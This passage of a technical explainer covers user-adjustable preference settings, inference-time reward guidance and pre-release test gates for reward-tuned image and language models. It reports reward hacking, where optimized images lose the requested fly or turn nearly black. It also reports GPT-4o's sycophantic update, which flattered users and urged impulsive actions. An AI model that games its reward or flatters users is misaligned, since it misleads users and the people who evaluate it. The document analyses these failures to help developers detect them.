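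All these terms are computed only on the training prompts. GenEval's prompts describe ordinary photographs of objects in various numbers, colors and positions, so a penalty computed on them never directly compares how the two models draw a woodcut. Some of the benefit carries over to other prompts, as DFR's results on DrawBench show, but DrawBench is a general test and the gain there was smaller.

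Developers could include unusual requests in training and apply the penalty but not the reward to them, much as Li and colleagues do with questions their model has already mastered. The reward would then not directly affect how the model responds to those requests, and the penalty would hold it to its original responses. This would protect only what the original model could already do, and none of these studies tries it on artistic styles.

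## Can preference become a setting that the user controls?

Regularization limits how far tuning toward one preference changes a model, but the developer still chooses that preference and its strength for every user. Developers can instead train the model on outputs that satisfy a preference to different degrees, each labeled with its level, and let the user pick the level. They can also make a preference adjustable after training by scaling the changes that tuning made, or apply a reward during generation without changing the model's weights.

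Preference settings already work for broad qualities such as brightness or general attractiveness. But a setting can only control what its score measures, and some scores are inaccurate for unusual styles.

### Training on labeled scores

SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2023, was an early method for giving users this control in chat models. A network rated the answers in the training data for attributes such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity, and the language model learned to write each answer from the prompt and its ratings. A user could then get a funnier answer by raising the humor value. Because this is supervised fine-tuning with no reward to maximize, low-rated answers stay in the data, and the model learns from them what a low rating means.

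Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to image pretraining in *MIRO*. They scored 16 million captioned pictures with seven models, including PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. They sorted each model's scores into bins with equal numbers of pictures, so a setting refers to a picture's rank in the training data. The network receives the seven bin numbers, s, as extra tokens beside the caption, c, and otherwise trains by ordinary flow matching.

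To generate a picture, the program runs the network with two such lists and combines the predicted velocities:

v = (1 + ω) · v(x_t, c, s⁺) − ω · v(x_t, c, s⁻)

By default, all seven scores are at their maximum in s⁺ and their minimum in s⁻. To strengthen one quality, the user can set every score in both lists to its maximum, then lower only that quality's score in s⁻. Both runs use the user's prompt, so the formula has no place for a negative prompt.

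According to Dufour and colleagues, this guidance corresponds to sampling from a distribution proportional to

p(x|c, s⁺) · [ p(s⁺|x, c) / p(s⁻|x, c) ]^ω

This is another exponential tilt, with the logarithm of the ratio as the score and ω in place of 1/β. Strong guidance can therefore narrow the outputs much as reward fine-tuning does, but the user can turn the guidance down. Dufour and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model keeps all the variety of its training data when averaged over every setting. That result doesn't cover the top setting, which is the default, and their main experiments don't measure diversity.

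The table shows why an adjustable setting is useful. All three rows come from small models (0.36 billion parameters) trained partly on machine-written captions.

| Model and setting | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score labels | 57 | 4.96 | 0.52 |
| MIRO, all scores at maximum | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
| MIRO, aesthetic score at 0.625, others at maximum | 75 | 5.24 | 1.18 |

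Turning down the aesthetic setting made the pictures less conventionally attractive but more accurate about objects, counts and positions. A user who cares more about accuracy can turn it down without retraining the model. In a separate comparison, a model with only an aesthetic label scored 33 on GenEval, while a similar model with no labels scored 52. A narrow score can therefore make a model follow prompts less accurately even without reinforcement learning.

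Producing the labels took about 369 hours of computing on H100 chips, a quarter of the total for preparing the data. A developer can also add the labels late in training. A model trained without labels for 450,000 steps and with them for another 50,000 scored 56 on GenEval and 0.88 on ImageReward, compared with 57 and 1.06 for a model trained with labels throughout. The benefit depends on the data. In *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), adding MIRO to a model trained only on ImageNet pictures raised GenEval by 5 points, and the overall improvement was smaller than in the original experiments.

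### Settings that move together

The seven scores overlap. When Dufour and colleagues raised only the aesthetic setting, HPSv2 and PickScore rose too. Some combinations of settings are also rare or missing in the training data. If each score had ten levels, there would be 10 million combinations for 16 million pictures, and because the scores are correlated, many combinations would have no pictures. A user can still enter one of these, but the model has to extrapolate from other combinations.

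*AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses more specific attributes and leaves the image model, a version of Flux, frozen. The user sets brightness, detail, realism or safety to a value between 0 and 1. Each attribute has its own small trained network, which turns the value into 32 tokens and adds them to the prompt. The user can combine several attributes.

Every setting depends on how its developers measured the attribute. AttriCtrl measures brightness as the average pixel value, and realism by whether the CLIP model scores the picture as closer to a description of a photograph or of a cartoon. It measures detail as the entropy of the picture's gray levels, which ignores where the pixels are, so a smooth gradient from black to white would get the highest possible score.

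Ten people judged sequences of pictures made with rising settings. They picked AttriCtrl's sequence as the most natural progression about 86% of the time, over sequences made by putting the request in the prompt or by editing a finished picture. AttriCtrl was much less reliable at matching the exact level requested. The table gives the average difference between the requested value and the value measured in the picture.

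| Method | Brightness | Detail | Realism | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number written in the prompt | 0.279 | 0.414 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| AttriCtrl | 0.206 | 0.360 | 0.251 | 0.300 |

If the requested values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that ignored them and always produced 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. Only the brightness setting has a clearly lower error. Users can therefore expect a higher setting to give more of a quality, but they can't rely on 0.7 to give the same amount each time. Chen and colleagues also found that more realistic pictures tended to be more detailed, probably because photographs in the training data have more texture. That would make it harder to get a plain, sparse photograph.

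Some settings can stay outside the user's control. Chen and colleagues recommend that administrators fix safety at its maximum and restrict who can change it.

### Examples as the setting

A language model can take its setting from a description and examples instead of a number. Spectrum Tuning, the method that Sorensen and colleagues developed to make models easier to steer, trains on long sequences of this kind. A sequence might describe a survey, then give a question and one person's answer, another question and the same person's answer, and so on. The program shuffles the pairs and leaves out the description 20% of the time. The loss counts only the answers:

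−Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ)

Here z is the description, xⱼ is a question and yⱼ is its answer. Some tasks, such as a list of poems in one format, have no questions. If the program has dropped the description, the first answer doesn't count either, because the model has little to base a prediction on.

The model predicts the first answer from only the description and the question. Its average loss is lowest when the probability it gives each possible answer equals the share of surveyed people who gave that answer. It predicts later answers better if it also uses what this person has already written.

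Sorensen and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama for one pass over about 38,800 sequences. They then tested the models on tasks from sources they hadn't used in training. The table gives averages over the three models. The loss is relative to Spectrum Tuning's, and the distance is between the model's probabilities and the true proportions. The last two columns count distinct valid outputs among 100 attempts.

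| Model | Loss on multiple-choice steering | Distance from true proportions | Valid outputs, description only | Valid outputs, three examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Same data, loss on first output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| Same data, loss on last output only | 1.02 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 |

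The last two rows support the explanation of how the training works. Training on only the first output made the model worse at learning from examples, and training on only the last output made it worse at working from a description.

Spectrum Tuning improved most over the base models when the prompt contained only a description, because base models rarely gave a valid output without examples. It improved steering from examples much less. Its multiple-choice loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was significantly better in only three and worse in two. On free-text tasks, it usually tied with the base model. Its outputs were closer to the true proportions than the base model's in 10 of 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and further away in one.

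The method also lacks some benefits of ordinary post-training. On general capability tests, the models did about as well as their base versions and worse than instruction-tuned ones. They often failed to meet exact requirements such as "In five words", and on a set of chat prompts with many such requirements, they had no significant advantage over the base model. Sorensen and colleagues think developers may need to combine these models with instruction-tuned ones or choose between them for each use.

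Developers also need data with many outputs from the same person or process, and the format of that data matters. The models used special tokens to mark descriptions, inputs and outputs, with initial values copied from instruction-tuned models. Starting from random values instead raised the multiple-choice loss by 44%.

### Turning a tuned model up or down

A developer who already has a reward-tuned model can make the tuning adjustable without more training. If the tuning is a LoRA, a user can scale the term it adds to the weights by a factor α, from 0 for the original model to 1 for the tuned one. If training changed all the weights, the developer can interpolate between the old and new weights. The same factor could also scale constant vectors that imitate reward tuning.

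An idealized case shows what α does. Suppose the tuned model is exactly the tilt of the reference model with penalty strength β. Mixing the two models' log-probabilities in the proportions 1 − α and α gives a distribution proportional to

p_ref(y|x)^(1 − α) · p*(y|x)^α ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp(α · r(x, y)/β)

Setting α to one half is therefore equivalent to doubling β. In the earlier pencil sketch example, the original model followed the request 80% of the time, and the tuned model, at β = 0.1, only 2.6%. The rate would be 25% at α = 0.5 and 53% at α = 0.25, so most of the lost controllability returns only at low values of α. Interpolating the weights only approximates this result, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

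Scaling an adapter adds little or no computation to generation, but offering several preferences takes more. Dufour and colleagues describe an earlier method, Rewarded Soups, that trains a separate model for each reward and averages their weights. Seven rewards would require seven training runs, plus a new average for each new mixture.

The main weakness is that α scales everything the tuning taught. If one training run made pictures glossier and lettering more legible, turning down the gloss also makes the lettering worse. Values above 1 or below 0 push the model beyond its two trained versions, and quality may break down there, as it often does when steering vectors change a language model's output. A useful test would scale down the tuning in DanceFlux, which draws weak versions of anger and fear, and measure how quickly angry faces return as α falls and what else changes.

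### Applying the reward during generation

The developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use the reward to guide each picture as it forms. In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) aim for the usual tilt of the model's distribution, with strength λ = 1/β. The user can change λ for each picture, switch to another reward, or set λ to zero to get the original model.

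To steer a half-finished picture x_t, the program needs to know how good the result is likely to be. The exact quantity is

V(x_t) = log E[ exp(λ · r(finished picture)) | x_t ]

The average covers all the finished pictures that x_t could still become, whereas many earlier methods scored a single average picture. If x_t could become a horse facing left or a horse facing right, the average picture is a blur of both, and its score is a poor guide to the score of either. Simulating many complete pictures at every step would be accurate but very slow.

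A Meta Flow Map is a model trained to jump from any noisy picture to a random sample of the pictures it could become. At each step, the program draws one or more of these samples and estimates V from their scores. It then calculates the direction of change to the noisy picture that would raise V fastest and adds it to the model's velocity.

Potaptchik and colleagues tested this on a model that generates images of ImageNet categories, using the request "A high-quality, high-resolution photograph of a tabby cat." Steering with a single sample per step earned higher rewards than generating 1,000 images and keeping the best, and it ran the network less than a hundredth as many times. Using more samples raised the reward further but slowed generation. The developer also has to train the Meta Flow Map first.

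Potaptchik and colleagues found that steering with one reward model didn't lower the scores from the other two. They take this as evidence against reward hacking, in which the system exploits flaws in the score. The evidence would be stronger if reward models had independent biases, but PickScore and HPSv2, two of the three in this test, both tend to favor attractive faces, so they could easily reward the same mistake. The requested picture was also of the kind that such models score highly.

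### Reward hacking with a frozen model

Freezing the weights doesn't prevent reward hacking. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied methods like ReNO that adjust the noise to raise a picture's score. When one such method, DNO, optimized an aesthetic score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly. When the reward was darkness, it made almost completely black pictures and lost the white cat in the prompt.

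DNO is designed to keep the noise statistically ordinary, but a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. MIRA instead penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the pictures the model would produce from the new noise and from the original noise. On a set of animal prompts, the CMMD distance from the original model's pictures was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. People preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 56% on the larger SDXL.

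Like other penalties, MIRA's trades some gain in reward for less reward hacking. Because it favors images that the original model would normally generate, it may also make it harder for users to get images that the original model rarely generates.

MIRA is also slow. It optimizes each picture for 50 rounds, and each round normally takes 100 denoising steps, so one picture needs 5,000 steps instead of the usual 100. Someone who makes many pictures with the same preference might use less compute by fine-tuning the model once.

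### Setting the mix

Some users want to control a whole batch, like the illustrator who needs a hundred pictures of horses, half facing left and half facing right. A reward that scores each picture separately can't express that request, so *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (Howard and Nüsken, 2026) lets the reward depend on the whole distribution of outputs.

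Suppose a model draws 90% of its horses facing left, and the reward is −λ(m − ½)², where m is the share facing left. A left-facing horse then has an effective score of −2λ(m − ½) relative to a right-facing one. This score is strongly negative while most horses face left and approaches zero as the batch nears an even split. At λ = 10, the optimum has about 59% facing left. A larger λ brings the share closer to half.

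Howard and Nüsken's program generates a batch of samples together, pushes each sample in the direction that improves the batch, and then reweights the samples to correct the proportions. In simple tests with a known answer, pushing alone moved the samples in the right direction but didn't reach the intended distribution, and reweighting fixed this. They also steered a protein model towards experimental results. The model put 79% of its samples in a closed shape, while the experiments suggested 25%. As λ rose, the samples moved closer to the experimental proportions.

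The method hasn't been shown to work for images. Howard and Nüsken warn that a batch of images may include near-duplicates, because the reweighting step copies some samples and drops others. The illustrator could get the right number of horses facing each way, but several could be versions of the same horse.

### When the score is wrong at every setting

Every method that relies on a score fails if the score doesn't reflect what the user asked for. In the pencil sketch example, applying the reward during generation can't raise the share of sketches above the original 80% at any positive λ, because the reward model gives the polished illustration a higher score. At λ = −2 the share would rise to 92%, but a negative setting favors everything the reward model scores low. If the reward model also gives low scores to smudged lines and distorted hands, the user will get more of those too.

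Labeled training has the same problem. Suppose a reward model gives the same low score to good woodcuts and botched photographs. The user then can't use the setting to request one without the other. This risk is realistic, because HPSv3 scored a clean picture far above one that matched a request for poor lighting and heavy noise. A user can turn such a score down, but no setting corresponds to a good picture of the kind they asked for.

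A single scale therefore suits people who want more or less of what the average annotator likes. Someone with different taste needs a different score, or a model that can learn from examples, as Spectrum Tuning teaches language models to do. For image models, a useful experiment would be to run the 300 requests for unattractive pictures from Guo and colleagues through MIRO at several aesthetic settings. The setting would restore some control if lower values produced the particular faults each prompt named, but if they just made every picture worse, it would only adjust overall quality.

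## Can tests before release catch the loss?

Tests before release can catch a large loss of controllability if they use enough prompts and compare the tuned model with its predecessor on measures that are not part of the reward. Such a test can serve as an evaluation gate, which a model must pass before training continues or the developer releases it. If any measure falls below a limit set in advance, the developer stops the release, or returns to the old model if the new one is already in use.

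*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes such a gate for a language model with 4 billion parameters. A new version must show a statistically significant improvement over the current one, and its accuracy can't fall by more than 5 percentage points on any of the test sets kept from earlier releases. A check that nobody ran counts as failed. If a release turns out badly, a single command restores its parent version. These checks cover problem solving, but the same structure would also work for control.

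### What to measure

A gate for controllability could test each of its four parts.

| Property | Image generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to an explicit request | Share of pictures that show the requested style, expression or object and leave out what the negative prompt names | Share of answers that have the requested format, tone or position, including positions the model doesn't favor |
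| Within-prompt diversity | Average distance between 12 pictures from different seeds | Average distance in meaning between 16 valid answers |
| Matching a requested distribution | Share of horses facing each way when the prompt describes an even split | Distance between the model's answers and those of a real survey group |
| Calibration | None, unless the system reports its confidence | Expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, for token probabilities and stated confidence |

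Many of the test prompts should ask for things that the reward model scores low, such as dim light or an angry face. The tests could also check for recurring features that no user requested. For example, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a vision-language model to answer four yes-or-no questions about the visual style of every test picture, whatever the prompt.

The limits depend on the product. A 10% limit on lost diversity would rule out even the most diverse version of DFR, the method that rewards a model for varied pictures, because that version lost between 12% and 25% of the original model's diversity. Developers who want the benefits of reward training may need to accept a larger loss of diversity but set a strict limit on any decline in how well the model follows instructions.

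### Which outputs can users reach?

A fixed list of prompts can't show whether different wording would have worked. GenCtrl, a sampling framework by Cheng and colleagues, instead estimates which levels of a quality, such as formality, a model can reach. It repeats the sampling from many opening prompts and keeps only the levels the model reached from all of them, to find those that users can reach wherever a conversation starts.

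The number of openings, k, depends on how strict the test is:

k ≥ log(ε δ) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the share of openings from which a level may be unreachable, δ is the accepted chance of error in this step, and ε is a small allowance for levels that the estimate wrongly includes. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure which of ten levels a model can reach from at least 90% of openings, ignoring levels that appear less than 5% of the time. If ε is 0.05, then 64 openings with 198 samples each would be enough, for a total of about 12,700 outputs.

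The guarantee applies to any model, but only for the inputs, openings and scoring program that the developer chose. It also doesn't show that outputs match requests. A model that ignored every request and wrote at a random level of formality would reach all ten levels, so Cheng and colleagues also measure how closely the output follows the request. A release gate would need both measures.

In one experiment, three small instruction-tuned models wrote stories with a requested level of formality, then received feedback on how each story had missed the target, for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range of formality, and all tended to write formal text. With five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B reached the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 3B did not. Even with feedback, the models often overshot the target.

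Image generators also had trouble producing the number of objects requested. When prompts asked for a number between 0 and 20, the best model had a median error of about 3.5 objects. Controlling an object's position was harder still, and Cheng and colleagues found that color saturation was not controllable. These experiments don't show what reward training changed, because they don't compare models before and after it. A developer could run the same program on both versions and check whether any levels had become unreachable.

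### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the old model obeys 90% of requests and the new one obeys 85%. With 300 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 300] ≈ 0.027

The fall is therefore about 1.9 standard errors. A gate that reacts only to falls significant at the 5% level (one-sided test) would miss it about 42% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the fall is about 3.4 standard errors, and the gate would miss it about 4% of the time.

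*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) uses simulated results from 200 test items to illustrate the problem. For a model that really was worse than its predecessor, the average estimated probability of a meaningful decline was 64%, below the 80% needed to block the release.

Both calculations treat the two models' results as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt makes the test more sensitive, because

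Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

Some prompts are hard for both models and others are easy for both, so the covariance is usually positive. Suppose that, out of 300 shared prompts, the new model fails 24 that the old one obeyed and obeys 9 that the old one failed. Obedience still falls from 90% to 85%, but only the 33 prompts on which the models differ help determine which is better. If the models were equally good, a split of 24 to 9 or worse would occur only about 0.7% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *TestPrism* (2026) uses in its release gate.

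Extra seeds also reduce noise. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, averaging over four pictures per prompt instead of using one cut the noise in SD3.5-M's score from about 1.3 points to 0.6.

### Failing to find harm

A release gate can block a new model only if a test detects harm, or it can use a non-inferiority test, which requires the data to rule out a fall larger than a set limit. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows why the choice matters. Under the first rule, a smaller and noisier test is easier to pass because it is less likely to detect harm.

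In one example, the largest allowed fall is 0.05, the true fall is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.10. The gate that tests for harm releases this model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 separate measures, the gate released the harmful model 99.7% of the time and the non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time, though that model was only barely past the limit on one measure.

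The stricter test also blocks good models. Suppose an update leaves the overall rate of obedience unchanged, but on 11% of prompts only one of the two models, old or new, obeys. If the test allows a fall of up to 3 points, the update would pass only about 47% of the time with 300 paired prompts and about 89% of the time with 1,000. If it had to pass four independent tests with 1,000 prompts each, it would pass all four about 62% of the time.

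Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, and every proposed update failed, including those from a series in which further training had raised average accuracy.

Small losses can also add up. *BRIDGE* (2026) mentions "bio-creep", a term from medical-device approval for the slow decline that can follow from approving too many changes. Five updates that each lose 4 points would all pass a 5-point limit but lose 20 points in total. Comparing each new model with a fixed older version as well as its immediate predecessor would reveal the decline.

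### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o passed most of the company's checks, but the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. That assessment was not based on an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward.

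Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' response. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward, so a model trained to win approval would tend to do well on it.

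OpenAI then changed its launch criteria, committing to block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgment and the user trial looks good. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "a single default can't capture every preference". The new criteria don't specify a test of how easily users can move the model away from that default.

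ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward for this personality favored answers mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the prompt. Users who hadn't chosen Nerdy therefore got some of its effects.

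Complaints from users and staff, rather than a falling test score, exposed the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. Pre-release tests for adjustable preferences should therefore also check the model with each setting switched off.

### What developers report

Developers publish comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, which is one part of control. The card also reports regressions. For example, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. The card's table of contents lists no section on calibration, output diversity or how well users can steer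 the model.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found that none gave calibration results. The review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

The paper proposes that every benchmark result include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. This would often take little extra work, since the calculation needs only a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. Long, open-ended answers are harder to assess because researchers haven't settled what counts as correct or how to measure confidence in them.

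This is a proposal about reporting, but a developer could turn it into a release criterion by setting a limit on how far calibration may decline. A limit on expected calibration error (ECE) alone would be too weak, because ECE can improve simply when accuracy improves.

### Checking the data before training

Developers can also look for problems before they train the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) runs a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each preference pair. This is a network that splits a model's internal activations into features that often match recognizable concepts. Features that are more active in the preferred answers suggest what the model will learn from DPO.

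Bhalla and colleagues tested these predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on a public dataset called Dolci. They started from a version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, to isolate the preference step. Predictions about broad features of the answers explained about 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), and the paper notes that such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the method may be less accurate on unfamiliar requests.

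The inspection found preferred answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model did become less likely to refuse harmful requests after DPO. The inspection also found answers that went along with users' speculative physics. A developer worried about control could use the same method to look for pairs in which the user asked for something rough or informal and the preferred answer was polished.

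Developers may not be able to fix a problem that a test finds. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop DPO from teaching unwanted behavior, including subtracting a score for that behavior from the reward. Some worked well on excessive formatting, though suppressing one kind, such as bold text, often reduced other kinds too. They also targeted four behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt. Only one of these, inventing links on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically significant amount.

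### Unreliable judges and familiar tests

Random mistakes by an automatic judge can hide a real decline. Suppose the share of pictures that follow the prompt falls from 90% to 85%. If the judge mislabels 10% of the pictures that follow the prompt and 10% of those that don't, the measured share falls from 82% to 78%. With 300 unpaired prompts per model, that 4-point drop is only about 1.2 standard errors.

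Bias is worse because adding prompts doesn't remove it. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that, for most prompts, preference scores rise with color saturation. If reward training makes pictures more saturated, a judge with this bias will favor the new model, and comparing it with its predecessor won't cancel the error. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) tells its judge not to choose a picture only because it is sharper or glossier. This kind of instruction may help, but people should still check a sample of both models' pictures.

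Some judges are unsuitable for particular tests. *DynEval* (2026) reports that the judge EvalMuse has difficulty with negation and counting, which would make it a poor choice for negative prompts. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's official program had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct.

A test also becomes less informative once developers train for it, as happened with GenEval for Tan and colleagues' image model. Choosing between finished models can cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly past the limit. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. As a related safeguard, *TestPrism* forbids using a failed result to guide further search on the same tasks.

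### Has a gate preserved control?

No published study appears to show that testing before release preserved controllability in a reward-tuned model. *The Frontier Must Grow* tests problem solving, and Zhang and colleagues didn't certify any update on real data. OpenAI's new criteria are commitments, and nobody has measured their effect on controllability.

Existing results suggest that a gate could catch a large loss. On Guo and colleagues' 300 requests for unattractive pictures, DanceFlux and Flux Dev differed by 20 points, which is about five standard errors even without pairing the results by request. A gate using those requests would almost certainly have blocked DanceFlux. But a gate that counted only fulfilled requests would probably have missed that SD3.5M responded more weakly to the same words after training on PickScore.
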